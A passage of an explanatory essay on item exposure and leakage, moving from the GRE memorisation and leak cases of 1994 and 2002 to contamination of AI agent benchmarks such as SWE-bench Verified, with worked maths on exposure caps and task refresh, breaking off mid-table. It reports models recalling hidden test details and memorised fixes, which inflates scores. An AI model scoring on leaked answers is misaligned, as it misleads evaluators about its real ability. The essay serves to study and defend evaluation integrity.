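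The best result in the table is in the last row, and it comes from having more items. The exam needs 12,000 × 40 = 480,000 showings a year, regardless of pool order. Spread over 400 items, that is 1,200 showings each. A limit of 300 showings requires 1,600 items, and with that many an operator could get the same protection from four quarterly pools of 400. The lower bound n/I on exposure still applies under rotation, since splitting the 400-item bank into quarterly pools raises the rate within each quarter from 0.10 to 0.40. If the operator brings the first pool back in the second year, the friends' notes cover 92% of it again.

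Whether rotation by date helps therefore depends on how soon people use stolen items. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when several pools are better than one against large-scale sharing. They judged each design by the expected number of leaked items a candidate would see and assumed, as the example here does, that the computer picks items at random. In the example, quarterly pools do better if fewer than about 44% (0.41/0.92) of the people who use the notes take the exam in the same quarter as the friends.

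### The GRE in 1994 and 2002

The computerised GRE started in November 1993 with a single pool. According to court documents that FairTest summarised, ETS used that pool until September 1994 and a second one for the next three months, although it had told the New York State Senate that it used many pools simultaneously. Based on Los Angeles Times figures, about a quarter of the exam's 420,000 candidates in 1994 took it on a computer, so around 100,000 people that year got their questions from one pool at a time.

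A year before the launch, two ETS test developers wrote that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they knew, and a colleague noted that no amount of exposure control could rule this out. The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, also warned publicly that if enough students took the exam on one day, they would collectively see a large percentage of the questions, according to The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993).

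Kaplan tested this in late 1994. It used 20 test-takers according to the first reports, or 22 according to Viadero (1998), *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*. They sat the exam in nine cities, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*. Kaplan did not give anyone a particular part to memorise, although its GRE director, Jose Ferreira, said that asking each person for ten questions would have been more efficient. The test-takers still brought back portions of about 200 questions. They took the exam over several weeks, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994), so most or all of them probably got questions from the same pool. ETS's president later said in her deposition that she was concerned about how much their tests had overlapped.

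ETS stopped the computerised exam for the last week of December, resumed it on 3 January 1995 and for several months limited how often it ran. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS's spokesman promised more item pools and hundreds of additional questions. The lawsuit ended in January 1998, when Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again.

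After these changes ETS maintained that it had enough pools to defeat a team of memorisers, but FairTest pointed out that nobody outside the company had checked this. The next group of memorisers was much larger than Kaplan's. On 6 August 2002 ETS announced that it would suspend the computerised GRE in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from 1 October. In its press release, which the Chinese education network CERNET reprinted in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), ETS said that websites in China and Korea were offering questions and answers from live versions of the exam.

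The year-long investigation behind the announcement compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in the affected region, where average verbal scores had gone up, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. That makes a worldwide change in the exam or its candidates an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the rise came from leaked questions. The sites carried past questions as well as current ones, and a public archive like this keeps a retired pool's questions available until the pool is used again.

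ETS replaced the computerised exam with paper versions on 23 November 2002 and 15 March 2003 and retired each version after a single use. This made the website archives useless, but it left candidates with two test dates instead of six days a week. The change affected more than 55,000 people a year, many of whom had not cheated. Lu Jie, a graduate who had taken the exam that March, told the South China Morning Post that most people studied for themselves (*Students angry at US test changes*). ETS had called the suspension temporary, but candidates in all four places could not take the whole exam on a computer in one day until August 2011 (Yun, 2011, *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test*).

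### How much a group can steal

Test overlap describes what one candidate can learn from one friend. The same reasoning extends to a group. Suppose that m people sit the exam independently and share everything they see. A later candidate gets item i with probability rᵢ, and the chance that at least one of the group has seen it is 1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵐ. The share of the later candidate's questions that the group already knows is, on average,

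Σ rᵢ[1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵐ] / n.

With m = 1, this is the overlap formula, Σrᵢ²/n. For larger groups it shows how much an operator loses by using the bank unevenly. With the same 400 items and 40 questions, and an exposure cap of 0.25, the program might use every item at a rate of 0.10, or use 160 items at the cap and ignore the other 240.

| Size of the group | Known questions, all items used equally | Known questions, 160 items at the cap |
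|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.7% |

Both exams obey the cap, but five people can learn three quarters of the questions in one and two fifths in the other. A real Sympson-Hetter exam falls between them, because the method keeps popular items near the cap and leaves part of the pool unused. In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) compared three ways of choosing items and found that picking the most informative item under Sympson-Hetter control was the most vulnerable to organised theft. They concluded that the damage could be very severe, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. A pool needs the most protection in its first weeks, because more candidates can still benefit from an early theft.

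Leaks also distort scores. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* cites a dozen studies in which reused, disclosed items became easier and separated strong from weak candidates less well. If the testing program keeps scoring with the old values for discrimination (a) and difficulty (b), it overestimates the ability of people who recognise the items, and the error grows with the share of leaked items in the test.

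Operators can look for such changes while the exam is running. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* applied a monitoring method to about ten days of answers from two pools of a large exam and flagged 32 of 2,905 items as possibly leaked. The method's nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, which would produce about 145 flags by chance, so the 32 are weak evidence that anything had leaked. Even reliable monitoring is useful only if the operator can replace compromised items. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, which deals with a reasoning test that researchers have used very often on the same online participants, remarks that monitoring "has no teeth" otherwise.

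An exposure cap limits what each test-taker sees, so it protects the exam only as far as test-takers keep the questions to themselves. When they share, each can learn every item that anyone in the group was given. To keep the chance that a group has seen any given item at 0.25, the operator of the 40-question exam needs at least 160 items for a test-taker who shares with no one. For 20 people who share everything, the exposure rate per test has to be about 0.014, which takes about 2,800 items. For a website with 1,000 contributors, it takes about 139,000. The operator usually can't know how many candidates are sharing, so it can't tell how many items it needs.

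## What does an exposure rate mean when the test-taker is an AI developer?

An exam operator has to guess how many candidates share their notes, but the operator of an agent benchmark can assume that each developer pools the tasks its models receive. A developer tests many models, and if they run on its own servers, it can keep every task and use it to train the next model. The operator therefore has to protect its tasks from developers, and an exposure rate that counts runs doesn't measure how much each developer has seen.

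Zhuang and colleagues argue that exposure control is as necessary for AI models as for people. They point out that models tend to do better on benchmarks older than their training data. But those models could have been trained on the questions without ever taking the test, because the questions were already public. An exposure cap can protect only tasks that the operator otherwise keeps secret.

Even for secret tasks, the risk from exposure to AI developers depends on which developers have received each task, rather than on how many times it has been shown. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) traces the interest in exposure to probability: the more often an exam shows an item, the likelier it is that someone has leaked it. If one candidate in 100 leaks a given item, the chance of a leak is about 10% after ten showings and 63% after 100. A developer that keeps its logs has the task after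 a single showing, and 99 more showings to the same developer add nothing. However, its private logs don't help its competitors, whereas an exam question on a public website helps every later candidate.

### What a developer receives from a run

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the servers receive the instruction and whatever the agent finds, including file contents, command output and the replies of simulated services. They normally don't receive the hidden tests or the reference solution. A run of music-harmony, for instance, wouldn't ordinarily send the hidden vocal ranges to Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably learned them some other way, which a cap on runs would not have blocked. Still, a developer that has the instruction and the files can write its own solution and tests.

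Kaplan's test-takers had to rely on memory, but an AI developer can retrieve the exact text of the tasks from its server logs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. For example, a company that trains on its users' conversations could unintentionally train on benchmark tasks that appear in them.

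An operator can ask for a no-retention agreement, under which the developer deletes each task after the run and doesn't train on it. If the developer always complies, its earlier runs give it no advantage in later ones. But the operator usually can't inspect the developer's servers, and a few lapses are enough to expose many tasks over time, so an exposure cap is still useful as a backup.

A stronger solution is for the operator to run the model offline on its own machines, so that the developer receives nothing. This requires suitable hardware and works only for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can be downloaded.

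Operators don't always run models on their own machines when they can. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on 2,815 questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. They chose this question bank because it was not public, which reduced the risk that the models had trained on it. They list 21 of the models as open-source but ran only three on their own machines and reached the other 35 through online services.

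Each model took a short adaptive test and also answered the whole bank so that the researchers could compare the results. This sent all 2,815 questions to outside servers. The adaptive tests for six closed OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, totaled 255 questions, so on their own they would have revealed at most 9% of the bank.

### How fast a developer sees the pool

Suppose every task has exposure rate r and the operator draws the tasks for each run independently. A developer's k runs then work like k candidates who share their notes. The chance that they all miss a given task is (1 − r)ᵏ, so the share of the pool that the developer has seen is, on average,

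1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

Setting this equal to 0.9 and solving for k gives the number of runs it takes to see 90% of the pool:

k = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − r).

The table applies both formulas to a benchmark that draws 105 tasks per run, the size of Claw-Eval-Live.

| Exposure rate r | Pool needed | Share seen after 10 runs | Runs to see 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,500 | 10% | about 229 |
| 0.10 | 1,050 | 65% | about 22 |
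| 0.25 | 420 | 94% | about 8 |

Eight runs are not many for a developer. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested between 61 and 94 versions of each of six models, saved during training. A developer that tested one model this often on a benchmark with an exposure rate of 0.01 would see between 46% and 61% of the pool. An operator can refuse to test that many versions, but must then decide how many runs each developer gets.

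The same formula gives the exposure rate per developer. Suppose a developer submits three models and the exposure rate per run, r, is 0.25. The chance that the developer has seen a given task is then 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, more than twice the 25% cap. To keep that chance at 25% over three runs, the operator has to lower the rate per run to about 0.091, which requires enlarging the pool from 420 tasks to about 1,150.

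The formula can also account for no-retention agreements. If the developer keeps the tasks from a random share f of its runs, r becomes f × r. With r = 0.25 and tasks kept from one run in ten, the developer would need about 91 runs instead of eight to hold 90% of the pool. It would hold 64% after 40 runs.

An operator might instead ensure that no developer gets the same task twice. The next table compares this rule with independent draws when each run uses 105 tasks from a pool of 420.

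| Run | Familiar tasks, independent draws | Pool seen so far | Familiar tasks, repeats barred | Pool seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 2 | 26 | 184 | 0 | 210 |
| 3 | 46 | 243 | 0 | 315 |
| 4 | 61 | 287 | 0 | 420 |
| 5 | 72 | 320 | no unseen tasks left | 420 |

If the operator bars repeats, the developer gets four clean runs before the pool is used up. With independent draws, some tasks remain unseen for longer, but a quarter of the test is already familiar by the second run and more than half by the fourth. In general, a pool of I tasks allows I/n clean runs per developer, which equals 1/r if the operator uses all tasks equally. At an exposure rate of 0.01, that is 100 runs.

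These figures measure what a developer could know. A developer gains nothing from its logs if it discards them, and it may still fail some of the tasks after training on them. The counts also omit repeated submissions and selective reporting, which can raise a published score even if every task is new.

### Exposure in adaptive tests of language models

The most direct evidence on exposure comes from ATLAS, an adaptive testing system that Li, Tang and colleagues first released in 2025 and describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). They took recorded answers to five question-and-answer benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Each benchmark had answers from between about 3,850 and 5,200 models. They used nine tenths of these models to estimate the properties of the questions and ran the adaptive test on the remaining 386 to 521.

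ATLAS starts with the question whose difficulty is closest to average ability. It then picks each later question at random from the five most informative, the randomesque rule that exam operators also use. It stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a set level, but not before 30 questions. The ATLAS paper reports exposure below 12% and an overlap of 11% to 23%, and concludes that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation in long-term use. The table shows the results for the strictest stopping level, a standard error of 0.1.

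| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Average test length | n/I | Reported average exposure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 7.6% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 21.3% |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 10.6% | 11.2% | 19.2% |

The exposure figure is an average over questions, so it is almost no use for judging exposure control. However the program chooses questions, the average equals n/I, the average test length divided by the pool size. ATLAS's reported averages are somewhat higher than n/I, probably because they leave out questions that no model received. For HellaSwag, that would mean the program used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 questions. The highest exposure rate in each benchmark is 100%, because every model gets the same opening question.

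Overlap is more informative because its formula, Σrᵢ²/n, also gives the average exposure rate of the questions in a typical test. It weights each question by how often the program shows it. On HellaSwag, a typical question in a model's test therefore went to about 11% of the models. Random draws from a bank of only 364 questions would produce the same overlap (41/364 = 0.113). ATLAS has far less overlap than a fixed test, where overlap is 100%, but the other 5,200 or so questions in its bank add little security.

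Small banks gave much worse results when ATLAS was run separately on each MMLU subject. College chemistry had 77 questions, and at the strictest stopping level ATLAS gave every model all of them. At the loosest level, the average test had 18 questions and the overlap was 42%.

### Why similar models share more tasks

The models in ATLAS ranged from near-random guessers to highly capable systems. This range lowers the average overlap, because a weak model and a strong one share few questions. Suppose the models fall into six equally large ability groups, and two models share 60% of their questions if they are in the same group and none otherwise. The mean overlap is then 10%. If the operator tests only models from the top group, the mean overlap is 60%, although the program hasn't changed.

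Choosing at random from the top five doesn't help much in that case. Suppose two models are so similar that the program ranks the questions in the same order for both throughout a 30-question test. It picks the first question from the top five, the second from the top six, and the thirtieth from the top 34. Both tests draw their 30 questions from the same 34, so they share at least 26, or 87%. ATLAS's fixed opening question doesn't change this minimum. In a real test the ranking shifts with every answer, so the overlap would be lower. But Li and colleagues don't report overlap among models of similar ability, so an operator can't use their averages to predict the overlap among the strongest current models.

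The medical exam shows how strong models can end up with the same questions. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, and 14 of the 38 models had an ability above that when they answered the whole bank. For all 14, the most informative questions are at the hard end of the bank. Hofmann and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their system, Fluid Benchmarking. If no model in the trial data could answer certain questions, the program assigns them all the same maximum difficulty, and a stronger new model is soon given them. Several new models from different developers would therefore get the same small set of questions.

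Neither Fluid Benchmarking nor the medical study limits exposure, and ATLAS's random choice is not a cap.

| Test | Rule for choosing questions | Opening question | Exposure cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Random choice among the five most informative | Same for every model | None |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Most informative | Same for every model | None |
| Medical study | Most informative | Random | None |

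The medical study randomizes only the start of each test. Its adaptive tests averaged 37 questions, so the mean exposure rate was 1.3%, but this is again n/I and would be the same if every model got the same 37 questions.

The designers of these tests mainly want to save money and time. The methods in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, have the same main aim. One of them, FAQ-PAI, makes some choices uniformly at random, records the probability of every choice, and uses those probabilities to correct the final score. The random choices are meant to keep the score accurate, but they would also spread exposure, and an operator could increase their share for that purpose.

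### Caps with only a dozen models

An exposure cap limits how often a task is used in the long run, but a benchmark may never run enough tests for the observed rates to settle. In van der Linden and Veldkamp's simulated law school exam, exposure rates had settled after 1,000 candidates. If a task's true rate equals a cap of 0.25, the standard error of its observed rate is 0.014 after 1,000 tests, but 0.125, or half the cap, after 12.

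Suppose the operator draws 105 of its 420 tasks at random for each of 12 models. Each task goes to three models on average, but by chance about 66 tasks go to five or more, about 13 go to none, and the most exposed task probably goes to eight. That task's observed exposure rate would be 0.67, even though the operator made no mistake.

Methods that react to live counts also react to this noise. Suppose the program would choose a task for half of the models if the task were always eligible. With a cap of 0.25, the task should be eligible with probability 0.5. To set that probability, the operator has to estimate how often the program chooses the task when it is eligible. If the task has been eligible for only four models, there is a 31% chance that at most one of them got it. The rule then sets the eligibility probability to 1, so the task goes unrestricted until more models arrive. If all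 four got it, the rule sets the probability to 0.25, half of what it should be.

Simulating the exposure rates in advance, as Sympson and Hetter did, avoids the noisy counts but requires a good guess about future models. The operator also needs trial data to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination. The medical bank had answers from more than 40,000 students, ATLAS used at least 3,467 models per benchmark, and Fluid Benchmarking used 102. Claw-Eval-Live had results from 13 models. An operator that adds new agent tasks every few months would have to run many agents on them before choosing tasks adaptively, and those trial runs would also expose the tasks.

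Estimates based on older models are also less accurate for newer ones. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC by estimating question properties from models released before May 2024 and then testing later models. At the strictest stopping level, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This is a moderate loss over a short period on a question-and-answer test. Agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks may change in ways that such a test does not capture.

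### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to count exposure by developer. The operator records every task it has sent to each developer, whatever the model, and caps the number of developers that can receive a task. This works with any number of models because it relies on a list rather than an estimated frequency. The operator doesn't have to count models it runs on its own machines.

The record is only as accurate as the operator's knowledge of who receives the tasks. An agent product from one company may use another company's model, so a single run can expose the tasks to both companies. A developer can also test through a partner's account. If the operator bars repeats, it has to supply n new tasks for every run after the first I/n.

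The operator could also cap exposure separately among frontier models, as Stocking and Lewis did for candidates of similar ability. The lower bound n/I then applies to the tasks useful for that group. With 105 tasks per run and a cap of 0.25, the operator needs 420 tasks of the right difficulty. If only a quarter of its tasks are that hard, it needs 1,680 in total. Splitting a dozen models into ability groups also makes each count even smaller, so this repair works badly with random draws.

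A cap within the frontier group can also lower the quality of the test. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of 100-question tests on MMLU, random selection included an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, and Fluid Benchmarking included only 0.01. The difference arises because faulty questions tend to discriminate poorly. If a cap forces the program to use less informative tasks, more faulty ones will probably get in, and the operator will have to check for them another way.

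An operator can remove chance variation in exposure rates by planning the whole series of runs in advance with fixed quotas, rather than drawing tasks at random for each model. For 12 models, it can divide the 420 tasks into four blocks of 105 and give each block to three models. Every task then has an exposure rate of exactly 0.25. The mean overlap between two different models is 2/11, or 18%, compared with 25% under independent random draws. Smaller blocks in varied combinations would spread this overlap more evenly among the pairs but would not change the mean.

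The operator has to know roughly how many models will be submitted, since a thirteenth model would upset the balance. It also has to keep the plan secret, or developers could work out which block is next. Quotas rule out adaptive selection, so a run needs more tasks for the same precision. Comparisons between models are also less precise when the models take separate blocks. If a model passes 60% of 105 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such models on separate blocks has a standard error of about 6.8 points. If both took the same block, differences in difficulty between the tasks would partly cancel out.

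For a benchmark with a dozen models, quotas combined with a record for each developer are more dependable than adaptive selection with probabilistic caps. The operator still has to decide whether a developer that submits three of the 12 models gets the same block of tasks for each. If the models get three different blocks, each is tested on new tasks, but the developer sees 315 of the 420 tasks. If they all get the same block, the developer sees only 105, but the second and third models may already have been exposed to those tasks.

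## Do newly written tasks prevent memorisation?

An exposure cap protects existing tasks by limiting how often they are used. An operator can also refresh the benchmark by adding new tasks. A model can't have memorised a task or its solution if neither existed when its training ended. This protection holds even if developers keep their logs, but only until they train their next models. A new task doesn't have this protection at all if its solution existed before training ended.

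### How agent tasks leak

Tasks and their solutions reach models by at least four routes.

| Route | Can an exposure cap close it? | Can a refresh close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on public web pages | No | Yes, until the next model's training |
| Training on logs of earlier runs | No, but it slows the leak | Yes, until the developer's first run on the new tasks |
| Training on published solutions and transcripts | No | Yes, until someone publishes the new ones |
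| Web search during the run | No | Only while no solution is online |

Many coding tasks begin as bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report, the discussion and the fix are online before anyone turns them into a task, so web crawlers can collect them for training data even if the benchmark rarely uses the task.

A cap does slow the leak of tasks through developers' logs. Dong and colleagues point out that tasks can also leak this way inside a company that tests agents on its own systems, if its evaluation logs end up in training data.

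Researchers often publish transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's attempts, so that others can study them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page, for example, draws on public transcripts of one agent's attempts at 6,271 coding tasks. Each transcript of a successful attempt contains a working solution. A benchmark operator can withhold its own reference solutions until it retires a task, but it can't stop other people from posting their solutions.

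Web search can leak answers during the test, so the model's training cutoff (the date of its newest training data) is irrelevant. If the benchmark runs on the operator's own copy of a website, Dong and colleagues suggest blocking outside retrieval and allowing only approved addresses. On the live web, where searching is part of the ability under test, they recommend dating the tasks and answers instead. Inside a company, the answers may also be in the document index the agent is supposed to search.

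### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of tasks made from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used the benchmark widely to report progress.

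On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it gave two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

The first signs of contamination came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

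OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, with 15 turns to draw out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the exact wording of the programmer's comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of a bug report and its fix, including the line numbers.

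Verbatim recall like this is strong evidence of exposure. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, but OpenAI used another model to check for that. The statement reports that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but it gives no figures for this. It also doesn't include how many tasks each model could recite or an estimate of how many points exposure added to its score.

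An exposure cap would not have helped in the edit_only case, because GPT-5.2 knew about the parameter from Django's public release notes.

The evidence of faulty tests comes from a separate audit by OpenAI. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

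The faults affected about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). If an agent without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the scores alone don't prove contamination. However, faulty tests increase the advantage from contamination, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, while an equally capable model that hasn't memorised it fails.

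OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. An agent-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken.

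The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the more lenient review, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too easy to pass. Lucky guesses or memory could explain other passes, and the audit doesn't separate these causes.

### How much exposure raises a score

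To measure the effect of exposure, researchers have to control what a model has seen. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training data.

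Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly its maximum. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (pieces of words), so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its data.

The models were only reciting memorised solutions. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought accuracy back down to the level of the uncontaminated models. Accuracy also fell when the models chose tokens more randomly, because one wrong token can derail a memorised solution. With 1,000 copies in the training data, a standard amount of randomness cut accuracy by a factor of 40. The drop was larger for long solutions than for short ones.

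A single copy had no effect on accuracy, but it made almost all the models assign a higher probability to the reference solutions than any amount of clean training would have achieved, according to the fitted trend. These models were far too small to solve MATH problems themselves, so the experiment can't show whether weak memorisation would help a capable model that is already close to the answer.

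*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each of the 2,048 new tasks has a database query or a Python function with one value missing, and the model picks from four candidates, only one of which passes the tests. A private list links each task's code to the right value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of success.

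For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small additions to a model's weights), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had results from an adapter trained on its answer and from one that was not, which rules out the possibility that the exposed tasks were simply easier.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming fields |
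|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all twelve gains. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because Singh trained only one adapter for each half and another training run might give different figures. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of a single exposure, because each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats.

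The gains survived rewording in Singh's experiment but vanished in Schaeffer and colleagues', probably because the models had to remember different things. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of tokens, which the model has to reproduce in order. In LeakScale, the model has to remember one short fact, and the code that identifies the task stays the same when the wording changes. Agent tasks can leak both long solutions and short facts. The vocal ranges in music-harmony and the name edit_only are short facts that a model can use in a solution it otherwise works out itself.

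If a cap still permits one exposure, how often a developer trains on a task matters more than how often the operator shows it. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a task that appears once in a huge set of web data will do little for accuracy, at least in small models. But a developer that has the task in its logs can train on it 64 or 1,000 times, even if the operator showed it only once. The cap therefore limits how many tasks leak to a developer but not how much the developer gains from each.

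If the developer already knows some of the tasks in a run, the score rises by the share of known tasks multiplied by the average gain on them. If a quarter of the tasks are known and the average gain is 10.66 points, the largest in LeakScale, the score rises by 2.7 points. With the same share, a model that would normally pass 60% of the tasks but now passes all the known ones gains 40 points on those, and its score rises by 10. On a 105-task run, a pass rate of 60% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the smaller rise would be indistinguishable from noise, but the larger one could change the ranking.

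### Refresh by date

With a date rule, an operator doesn't need to know what a model has seen. Under Jarmak's rule, a task is eligible for a model only if the task's material first became public after the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff is the end of June 2025, a task based on a bug report from August is eligible and one based on a report from May is not, even if the operator writes both tasks in September. The August task is ineligible for a model with an October cutoff.

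Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, take this rule to its limit. CoArena is their website for comparing agents that operate a computer. A user submits a job, two agents attempt it at the same time on separate virtual desktops, and a person picks the better result without knowing which agent produced it. For a task submitted at time s and agents with training cutoffs t₁ and t₂, the contamination indicator is

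c = 1 if s ≤ max(t₁, t₂), and c = 0 otherwise.

Every comparison that counts towards the ratings must have c = 0, meaning that the task is newer than both agents' training cutoffs. In the paper's worked example, the agents start 45 seconds after the user submits the task. An agent's training data normally ends before its developer puts it into service, so the condition holds automatically. A person judges the results, so there is also no reference solution to leak.

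A user could still submit a task very similar to an earlier public one. Kovuru and Jannu measure similarity by splitting each text into overlapping groups of three consecutive words, then dividing the number of groups the texts share by the number of distinct groups across both texts. They give 0.55 as a threshold for counting a task as a duplicate.

Short tasks can easily get past this check. "Book a table for two in Leeds on Friday" and "Book a table for four in Leeds on Friday" each contain seven three-word groups. They share four out of ten different groups in total, so the similarity is 0.4 and the second task counts as new. The check at submission is narrower, since it covers only the user's own recent tasks. Kovuru and Jannu leave the actual duplicate rate to be measured, and all the figures in the paper are illustrations, not results from the site.

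The date rule also relies on dates that can be wrong. Jarmak notes that a developer may announce a cutoff without saying whether later fine-tuning used newer material. Programmers may have discussed a bug in a public chat before anyone filed a report, and a developer may have had private access to material before its publication. An operator can instead use the model's release date, which is public and normally later than the cutoff. Nebius, a cloud computing company, runs SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new GitHub tasks. Its *SWE-rebench* announcement describes tracking contamination by model release date.

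### Results from dated benchmarks

LiveCodeBench provides the clearest early evidence that training cutoffs matter. It collects programming problems and records their publication dates. According to Jarmak, LiveCodeBench reported in 2024 that some families of models did substantially worse on problems published after their cutoffs. A drop at the cutoff is stronger evidence of memorisation than a generally low score, because each model has its own cutoff.

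LiveBench, also from 2024, combines recent questions with frequent updates and objective marking. Singh notes that refreshed benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench don't measure how much contamination changes a score, though they reduce the risk of it.

SWE-bench-Live applied the SWE-bench method to a continuing supply of new bug reports. In its 2025 results, the same systems scored well below their results on the fixed benchmark. In another comparison, models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on other tasks from popular Python projects. But new bug reports may be harder than old ones, and neither comparison rules this out.

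*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) shows how an operator can produce new tasks in bulk. The researchers started with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports and kept the 153,400 or so that had resolved a single report and included tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and the tests were run before and after the original fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and all of the failing tests had to pass after it. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 formed the first benchmark. After comparing models' results on this benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers concluded that some models' scores on the older benchmark might be inflated.

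Automation makes it practical to refresh tasks, but it checks quality less well than people do. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict how human reviewers would rate each task. The model agreed with reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were correct, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It agreed with them 79% of the time on whether the bug report was clear, which was no better than always giving the more common answer. Human reviewers had let many faulty tasks into SWE-bench Verified, so a low score on automatically made tasks could also reflect unfair tests.

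By 2026, SWE-rebench had become a regular series, and its notes for January ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first. The next update used bug reports filed between 2 January and 1 March. The top six models' scores spanned nearly six points, compared with 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-rebench February Results*, an article on the news site AI Productivity, interprets the wider gap as a sign that contamination had hidden real differences.

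That is possible, but faulty tests would also leave the best models with similar scores just below the highest achievable one. Small batches also add noise. The spring 2026 update had only 110 new tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, so its pass rates are about as uncertain as those from a 105-task run.

Comparing two models over two periods gives a better test. Suppose model A's training ended in December and model B's in March. The table shows invented pass rates on tasks from two quarters.

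| Model | Tasks from January to March | Tasks from April to June |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained to December | 50% | 45% |
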